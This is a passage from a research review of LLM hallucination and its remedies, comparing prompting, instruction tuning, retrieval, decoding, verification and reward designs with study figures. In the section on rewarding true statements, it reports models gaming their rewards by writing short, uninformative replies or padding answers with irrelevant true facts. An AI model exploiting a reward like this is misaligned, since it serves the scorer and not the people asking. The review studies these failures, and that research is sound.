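| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty improved every model's score, which is good evidence that a precise instruction can work even without a source. The check worked about as well as the instruction for Grok and Claude, and clearly better for Gemini and GPT-5. Using both gave the best results.

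Instructions can also make a model far less cautious. GPT-5-mini declined most questions when it wasn't told how they would be scored, but only 1.5% after Kalai and colleagues told it that abstaining earned nothing. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, while its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right.

The models had more trouble with high thresholds. They generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not by enough. Unless they used the check, all four had negative scores with penalties of 3 and 9 and would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although the rubric made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

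Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that, outside a test, people rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. Without a stated threshold, the model has to infer the stakes from the question. The test also used short questions with one right answer, whereas a long report contains many claims, some of which may deserve a stricter threshold than others.

### Training models to follow instructions

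If prompts have only a partial effect, training models to follow them better might help. Two studies from 2024 seem to disagree about whether such training makes models more faithful.

*The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024) compared base models with versions trained further to follow instructions or hold conversations. It averaged the results of several tests into a faithfulness score and a factuality score, each out of 100. The table shows the difference in scores between each tuned version and its base model.

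| Base model | Tuned version | Faithfulness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | −0.8 | +11.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 13B Chat | +2.6 | +0.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | +4.6 | −4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Zephyr 7B | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| Mistral 7B | OpenHermes 2.5 | +5.3 | +2.0 |
| Falcon 7B | Falcon 7B Instruct | +0.8 | −2.8 |

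Hong and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves faithfulness more consistently than factuality. Faithfulness rose in five of the seven comparisons, but most of the changes were small.

Training a model to follow instructions in general can make it worse at following an instruction to use only the source text. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model, to answer questions and write summaries from supplied passages, then trained it on general instruction data. Its score for following open-ended instructions, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 0.30 to 0.74. Its faithfulness on summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55, even though the prompts for these tasks explicitly said not to include information beyond the passages.

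The studies used "faithfulness" to mean different things. Wu and colleagues used SummaC, the sentence-by-sentence entailment check, to test whether the passage supported the output. Hong and colleagues scored summaries by their word overlap with a reference text, which is a weak measure of unsupported additions. Their average faithfulness score also included two tests of following instructions, one of which checks whether a response obeys detailed rules. Training a model to follow instructions should raise its scores on such tests whether or not it invents fewer facts. Hong and colleagues attribute Mistral's gain in faithfulness mainly to the instruction tests and the summaries.

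LLaMA-7B had also just been trained to stay close to its source, so its faithfulness could fall further than that of the base models on the leaderboard. To study the two kinds of training separately, Wu and colleagues had removed examples with a source text from their instruction data, so the second stage trained the model to answer from memory. The results agree better where the training data overlap. Vicuna's developers trained it on shared ChatGPT conversations, which Wu and colleagues also used, and Vicuna is one of the two models whose faithfulness fell on the leaderboard.

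The second stage had made the model wordier, so Wu and colleagues considered whether longer answers explained the drop. Faithfulness fell more for long answers but also fell substantially for answers no longer than the reference. SummaC's difficulty with sentences that combine facts may have exaggerated the drop.

They also found the reverse effect when they trained Vicuna on passage-based tasks. The model became more faithful, but its score for following instructions fell by 37.9%. Mixing both kinds of data helped. A further round of training on the model's own responses, using only those that automatic judges rated highest, raised faithfulness by up to 18.8% compared with mixing alone and preserved the ability to follow instructions. The conflict therefore seems to come from the training examples, not from a general incompatibility between following instructions and being faithful.

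Results for later models were also mixed. Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024), in *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?*, ran the leaderboard's tests on models including Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Instruction tuning helped every model on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, but none on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge. This makes sense because instruction tuning can teach a model to reject a familiar myth, but its examples can't supply every fact the model is missing.

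Supplying missing facts during fine-tuning can do harm. According to Kalai and colleagues, a 2024 study by Gekhman and others found that fine-tuning on new information could at first lower the hallucination rate and later raise it. Yona and colleagues describe a problem that may explain the later rise. The right training response depends on what the model has already learned, but developers usually write the responses in advance. If a model has never been trained on a person's birthday and the example gives the date, the model may learn to produce a date whenever someone asks for one. If it has already learned the birthday and the example says "I don't know", it learns to withhold an answer it could give. The same example can therefore suit one model but not another, or no longer suit the same model a month later.

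Training a model to reason can also make it worse at abstaining when it should. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that the reasoning versions abstained correctly 24% less often on average. They did worse even on mathematics and science questions from which the researchers had removed essential information, and they often made up the missing details. Allowing one of them to reason for longer improved its accuracy on solvable problems but not its abstention, which sometimes got worse.

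With another model family, Tülu 3, the researchers could see where in training the change occurred, because its developers had released a copy after each stage. Learning from example responses and human preferences improved abstention in most situations. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then reduced abstention, probably because rewarding a model for the correct number gives it no reason to reply that a problem has no solution. The earlier gains may be somewhat inflated, since the Tülu training data included examples similar to some of the test questions.

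### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Yona and colleagues argue that a model would still hallucinate even if training solved all these problems and made it perfectly obedient. To follow the instruction "say only what is true", it would have to be able to tell its true answers from its false ones. Their argument depends on the difference between calibration and discrimination. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. It discriminates well if its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

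Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 100% to the six right answers and 0% to the four wrong ones. Both are perfectly calibrated. If a user tells them to give no false answers, B can withhold the four wrong ones, but A has no basis for choosing among its answers, so it has to give all ten or none.

A third model, C, has 99% confidence in its right answers and 95% in its wrong ones. It discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. If a user tells it to answer only when it is more than 75% sure, it will give all ten answers. This problem is easier to fix, because a developer who notices it can set the cut-off at 97%.

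The models could have scored negatively in the open-rubric test because they had no useful sign that an answer was wrong, or because they were generally overconfident. The consistency check raised scores at every penalty, which suggests that the models had some useful information about their errors that they didn't use when they answered only once.

Researchers often measure discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, by the area under the ROC curve. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues found that published values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. Kang and colleagues reported 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies.

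The value was 0.71 in the simulation described earlier, where a model had to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. Yona and colleagues also report how many right answers are lost when discrimination is better.

| Area under the curve | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | about 28% |
| 0.95 or above | less than 5% |

The often-quoted 52% loss therefore applies to discrimination near the bottom of the published range. It also comes from simulated data, so it is worth comparing with real models.

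The *Nature* results allow a rough comparison. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy and score imply that the consistency check cut its wrong answers from 28 to 9 per 100 questions and its right answers from 71 to 61. For a yes-or-no signal like this, the area under the curve is the average of the share of right answers kept (86%) and the share of wrong answers withheld (68%), which is about 0.77, in the middle of the range Yona and colleagues report. The model lost 14% of its right answers, much less than 52%, because the target was less strict, and 13% of the remaining answers were still wrong.

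Gemini 4 Carbon is a harder test for the argument. Per 100 questions, it gives about 58 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and leaves 37 without a full answer. It can't have lost 52% of its right answers, because it would have needed 121 right answers to 100 questions before the loss.

Carbon's actual loss depends on how many of the 37 it would have got right by guessing, which Google hasn't had to reveal. When GPT-5-mini had to guess, about 9% of its extra answers were right. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figure was about 27%, assuming that it then answered everything. If Carbon's rate fell between the two, it withheld roughly 3 to 10 right answers, or 5–15% of those it could have given. Its area under the curve would then be about 0.85 to 0.91, at or above the top of the range. This estimate is rough because the models answered different questions and Carbon's 37 may include some partly correct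 answers.

Carbon's result weakens the idea that poor discrimination is a fixed limit, but not the claim that caution loses correct answers, since even on the favourable estimate Carbon withheld some answers it could have got right. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can always avoid errors by abstaining. Yona and colleagues are concerned with how much useful information it must give up to do so, and better discrimination reduces that amount.

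Yona and colleagues also cite evidence that some errors leave no trace in a model's internal activations. Tools that read these activations to predict whether a statement is true often fail on new kinds of question. Joglekar and others taught models to confess when they had deliberately broken a safety rule, but this training didn't make them report their hallucinations. Yona and colleagues reason that a model can't confess to an error it doesn't recognise. Other researchers think that models do represent the truth internally and that better tools will find it, but Yona and colleagues doubt this holds for every rare fact.

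In other cases, a model seems to have the information it needs to abstain but answers anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, yet still fail to abstain on the latter. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise found models expressing uncertainty in their reasoning before giving a confident final answer. Changing how models are rewarded might correct these errors, but making them better at recognising unanswerable questions wouldn't.

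The two findings are compatible because they involve different kinds of question. A model can detect that a mathematics problem lacks a number by reading the problem, but nothing in a request for a stranger's birthday shows whether the date it produces is right. Summarising a passage also differs from answering from memory in this way, because the passage is in the prompt. LLaMA-7B still had the passage when it began adding information to its summaries, and it had stayed much closer to such passages before its second round of training. The problem was how it had learnt to respond, which developers can change without adding to its stored knowledge.

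## What reduces hallucination, and does it work in every task?

Developers can reduce hallucination by changing a model's training text, the documents it is given before answering, or the way it chooses words, or by revising its drafts. Many of these changes also make the model write less, so a lower hallucination rate is hard to interpret without measuring how much correct content was lost.

### Cleaning the training text

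For FaithDial, people rewrote unsupported replies. A program can do something similar by splitting each training text into atomic claims, checking them, deleting those that fail and having a language model join the rest into a new text.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested this on biographies, plots and definitions of medical terms, using three models of about 7 billion parameters each. The table shows the biographies that Mistral 7B wrote after training on different texts.

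| Training text | Correct claims | Claims per biography | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia openings | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Mistral's own biographies, claims kept at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Mistral's own biographies, only claims Wikipedia supports | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Mistral's own biographies, only claims a probe accepts | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

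The probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside the network as it processes a claim and predicts whether the claim is true. Text that passed the probe contained more errors than Wikipedia text but made a better training set, probably because it covered only things Mistral had already learnt and so avoided the problem with unfamiliar birthdays described earlier.

Keeping claims at random still produced about half of the improvement, raising accuracy to 53.4%, so much of the gain may have come from the program writing less and refusing more. Biographies from the best version also contained fewer correct claims, about 8 compared with about 19 before training. Some of that loss comes from the design of the experiment, because the researchers had cut all the training texts to similar lengths to compare them fairly.

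### Keeping the output close to the source

Copying words from the source only partly reduces hallucination. The networks that wrote basketball reports still attached copied figures to the wrong team, and the dialogue system CTRL often copied background text that didn't respond to what the other speaker had said.

Context-aware decoding works on a finished model. At each step, the model predicts the next token twice, once with the source in the prompt and once without it. A program then favours tokens that the source made more probable. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives a general form for the score of a token *w*:

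score(*w*) = *a* × log P(*w* | with source) − *b* × log P(*w* | without source)

Suppose a user supplies the council leaflet that lists a parking permit at £60, while the model remembers £75. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each price as one token. With the leaflet, the model gives each price a probability of 0.5. Without it, the probabilities are 0.2 for £60 and 0.8 for £75. If *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the relative weights become:

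- £60: 0.5² / 0.2 = 1.25
- £75: 0.5² / 0.8 ≈ 0.31

The model now chooses £60 about 80% of the time instead of 50%. That is an improvement if the user wants to know what the leaflet says. If the council has since raised the price to £75, the change makes the answer more faithful to the leaflet but more often false. Huang makes this point about a passage with a wrong date, and recommends testing such methods on passages that are correct, misleading or missing the answer.

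The method needs two predictions for every token and access to the model's probabilities, which a plain text interface doesn't provide. It also needs a limit on the candidate words, because a word that is nearly impossible without the source can get a high score even when it is also unlikely with the source. Cherif warns that constraining the choice of words may make the text less fluent and less varied.

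### Retrieving documents

Retrieval-augmented generation supplies a source when the user has not given one. A program turns the question or conversation into a search query, finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes its answer from those passages.

Shuster and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, showed early on that retrieval could reduce hallucination in dialogue, where the query has to take several turns into account. Human judges found hallucinations in 68.2% of replies from a model without retrieval, compared with 7.9% when the system read five documents. With 25 documents the rate was 19.8%, perhaps because a longer text contains more nearly relevant facts to mix up. The judges also found the replies with retrieval less engaging.

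Later results are more modest. Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, reviewed 44 studies and reported that retrieval reduced hallucinations by 30–50%. They rated only 11 of the studies as high quality and did not pool the results because the studies measured such different things. In the HalluHard conversations, web search was also less effective at preventing misreported references than invented ones.

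Retrieval can add errors. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested two small models on four question sets, with and without retrieved documents. On average, the documents cut Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers from 61.4% to 46.5%. Llama 3.1 8B's right answers rose from 32.1% to 37.7%, but its wrong answers also rose, from 53.1% to 54.1%, because it abstained less often. On MuSiQue, whose questions require linking several facts, Llama's wrong answers rose from 64.7% to 73.0%, while its right answers rose only from 10.5% to 12.5%. Seeing relevant documents seems to have made Llama answer questions that the documents did not settle.

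Specialist products have the same problem. *SoK* (2026), a review of systems that search repeatedly, cites hallucination rates of up to 33% for legal research tools, despite vendors' claims. It attributes these errors to on-topic passages that lack the needed fact, conflicting documents, and models' tendency to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt. Repeated searching adds another risk, because a false claim in an intermediate step can shape the next query and bring back pages that seem to fit the claim.

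The wording of a question matters too. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) used keyword search and found that paraphrases of the same question retrieved different documents. With these documents, a model answered many questions correctly under some wordings but not others, when it had previously got them wrong under every wording.

Supplying the right documents doesn't guarantee a faithful answer. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) gave three tools the same queries about the same documents and found hallucinations in 12 of 40 responses. Google's NotebookLM, which cites passages explicitly, hallucinated in 2 of 15, ChatGPT in 6 of 15 and Gemini in 4 of 10. These samples are too small to rank the tools with confidence.

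When retrieved text conflicts with what the model learned in training, a system can label each statement as coming from a document or from the model. In one experiment that Huang describes, these labels raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another.

### Checking and revising a draft

A system can also write first and check afterwards. Huang describes three versions:

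- RARR searches for evidence about the claims in a draft, tests whether the evidence agrees with them and rewrites those that conflict.
- Chain-of-Verification has the model write questions about its own draft, answer them and revise the draft to match.
- Conformal factuality gives each claim a confidence score and removes those below a cut-off, or makes them vaguer.

The third method requires example answers whose errors are already known. A developer can then set the cut-off so that, say, 90% of answers contain no false claim. This guarantee holds on average over questions like the examples, so it can fail badly on one kind of question. An answer with every claim removed would also count as containing no false claim.

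A RARR edit can be backed by good evidence and still change what the writer meant. Chain-of-Verification relies on the model's own knowledge, so a model that has learnt a false date may confirm it. Outside evidence should help with that, and *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that web search made five Qwen3 models better at detecting, locating and correcting hallucinations. Weaker models gained the most and the strongest gained little, though some weaker models with search still did worse than the best models without it.

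For short answers, the clearest evidence comes from the consistency check described earlier. It removed far more of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers than of its right ones, but it requires a second attempt at every question.

Basu and Huynh give reductions of 20–35% for systems that check themselves and 85–95% for systems in which experts review the output. The second range is unsurprising, because a clinician who reads every sentence can delete most of the false ones, but this review takes up much of the time that automation was supposed to save. Their table also lists a 20–40% reduction for red teaming, where people deliberately try to make a system fail, but the abstract describes the same figure as an improvement in detection, which doesn't by itself remove errors.

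### Rewarding true statements

Ordinary preference training can make hallucination worse. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might produce a confident sentence about Sydney and a bare "Canberra", and a rater might prefer the first. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, changed a common method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Their version, F-DPO, labels every response as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred response is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, it swaps them. It then minimises this loss for each pair:

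loss = −log σ(β × (*m* − λ × Δ*h*))

Here *m* measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Δ*h* is 1 if only the rejected response is hallucinated and 0 otherwise, so the model has to separate a true response from a false one by a wider margin (set by λ) than it needs between two true ones. β controls how sharply the loss changes with the margin.

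The experiment covered seven models. GPT-4o-mini scored each response from 0 to 10, and anything below 5 counted as hallucinated. Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate of five models. F-DPO did better than standard DPO on all seven and cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 42.4% to 8.4%, though Qwen3-8B also became slightly less helpful. But Gemma 2 2B hallucinated more after F-DPO (11.6%) than with no extra training (9.8%). GPT-4o-mini also supplied the factuality labels for training, so some of the improvement may come from the models learning to match its scoring.

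Other researchers reward a model for the facts in its own new responses. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write long answers. A program counted the claims in each answer (*T*) and those that web evidence supported (*F*), and the reward combined three parts:

reward = *F* / (*T* + 1) + λ × log(1 + *F*) + μ × *R*

The first part rewards precision and the second rewards detail. *R* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. The table shows results averaged over six tests, and GPT-4o judged the comparison in the last column.

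| Rewarded for | Supported claims | Number of supported claims | Preferred to original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The second version of the reward looks best if only facts are counted, but it led the model to pad its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early trial replied that he was an immigration attorney and then recited facts about immigration law. Rewarding relevance solved most of this problem but lowered precision by about six points. Checking the claims also took 32 high-end chips, as many as the training itself.

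*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward, which is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the response and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. After this training, Qwen3-8B made 13.6 claims per biography instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). This is a much better result than in the Mistral experiment, where more than half of the correct claims disappeared. The two experiments used different models and checkers, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

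A response that says almost nothing can earn the full reward because it contradicts nothing. When the researchers set too weak a penalty for drifting away from the original model, training produced a model that exploited this by writing short, uninformative replies. The reward also doesn't penalise invented details that no retrieved page mentions.

Another approach uses fewer resources by leaving out the web pages and rewarding a model for staying within what it learned in pretraining. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this approach but acknowledges that it could reinforce the original model's mistakes.

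### Rewarding abstention

Wei and colleagues compared two training rewards. The two-way reward gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, while the three-way reward gives 0 for abstaining.

Their training method has the model respond to each question several times and compares each response's reward with the average for that group. Suppose one response is wrong and another abstains. Under the two-way reward both get −1, so training doesn't favour abstaining over answering wrongly. Under the three-way reward the abstention scores higher, and the model becomes more likely to abstain on similar questions. If the group also contains a right answer, that answer scores highest and the model learns to attempt such questions.

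The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents. The last column is what remains after right and wrong answers.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The three-way reward produced about 8 fewer right answers and about 29 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the two-way reward. Without documents, it cut wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5% and left right answers almost unchanged, at 31.0%. Right answers fell more for Qwen2.5-7B, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

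*KARL* (2026) reports a worse outcome, an "abstention trap", for fixed three-way rewards. Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the model learns to abstain. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all earn the same reward and learning stops. Both studies used Llama, so the trap probably depends on the training questions and settings as well as the model.

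Developers can also adjust the reward a model gets for saying "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing this reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, vary this reward during training according to the results of the model's repeated attempts. Their method beat the fixed reward on only 17 of 31 datasets, without losing accuracy.

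### Putting uncertainty into words

A long answer may contain one doubtful claim among twenty good ones, and refusing the whole request would lose the good ones too. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) instead trains a model to stop or leave gaps. A larger model compares each fragment of the model's own answers to a set of tasks with a correct answer. In a biography, the method deletes the wrong fragments. In a mathematical solution, where later steps depend on earlier ones, it replaces everything from the first error onwards with "Unsure from here". The model is then trained on the edited answers.

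With the most cautious setting, 87% of the fragments in Llama 3 70B's answers were correct across biographies, mathematics, coding and medicine, compared with 51% after ordinary training. But the answers were about half as complete. A developer who wants fuller answers can build the training texts from the model's better attempts.

Another version keeps the doubtful fragments and marks them as "Unsure". The reader gets the complete answer and can see what to check, which is useful if the marks are in the right places and the reader has time. The false statements remain in the text, so anyone who copies it without the marks will spread them.

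### Comparing the four tasks

Lamba and colleagues point out that hallucination benchmarks often cover only one task, and the evidence for remedies is just as uneven. Most of it comes from question answering, because short answers are easy to grade and "I don't know" is a natural reply. A model summarising a text or describing a table would instead abstain by leaving out a single claim, and rewarding it for that could easily make it leave out too much. In the closest experiment for summaries, Wu and colleagues trained a model on its own highest-rated responses.

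In the table, "untested" marks a combination that none of the studies discussed here measured directly.

| Remedy | Summarisation | Data-to-text | Dialogue | Question answering | Faithfulness and factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning training text | Fewer false names and dates | Some hallucination remains with ToTTo's cleaned texts | More faithful replies with FaithDial | More accurate biographies, with less detail | Improves whichever one the filter checks |
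| Copying, or decoding towards the source | Fewer errors where systems copy | Copied figures can go to the wrong team | Faithful but often unresponsive | Follows the passage, right or wrong | Can raise faithfulness and leave factuality unchanged or worse |
| Retrieval | Untested | Untested | Large early gain, less engaging replies | Usually helps, sometimes adds errors | Can improve factuality while answers still misreport their sources |
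| Checking and revising | Weak evidence from medical reports | Untested | Untested | Fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones | Depends on the evidence used for checking |
| Rewards for true statements | Some gain from training on highly rated responses | Untested | Untested over several turns | Large gains in small models | Mostly tested for factuality, with faithfulness to a supplied text left open |
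| Rewards for abstention | Untested | Untested | Untested | Far fewer wrong answers, at some cost in right ones | Improves factuality, with faithfulness not measured separately |
| Marking uncertainty | Untested | Untested | Untested | Tested on biographies and medical questions | Warns the reader but leaves the claim unchanged |
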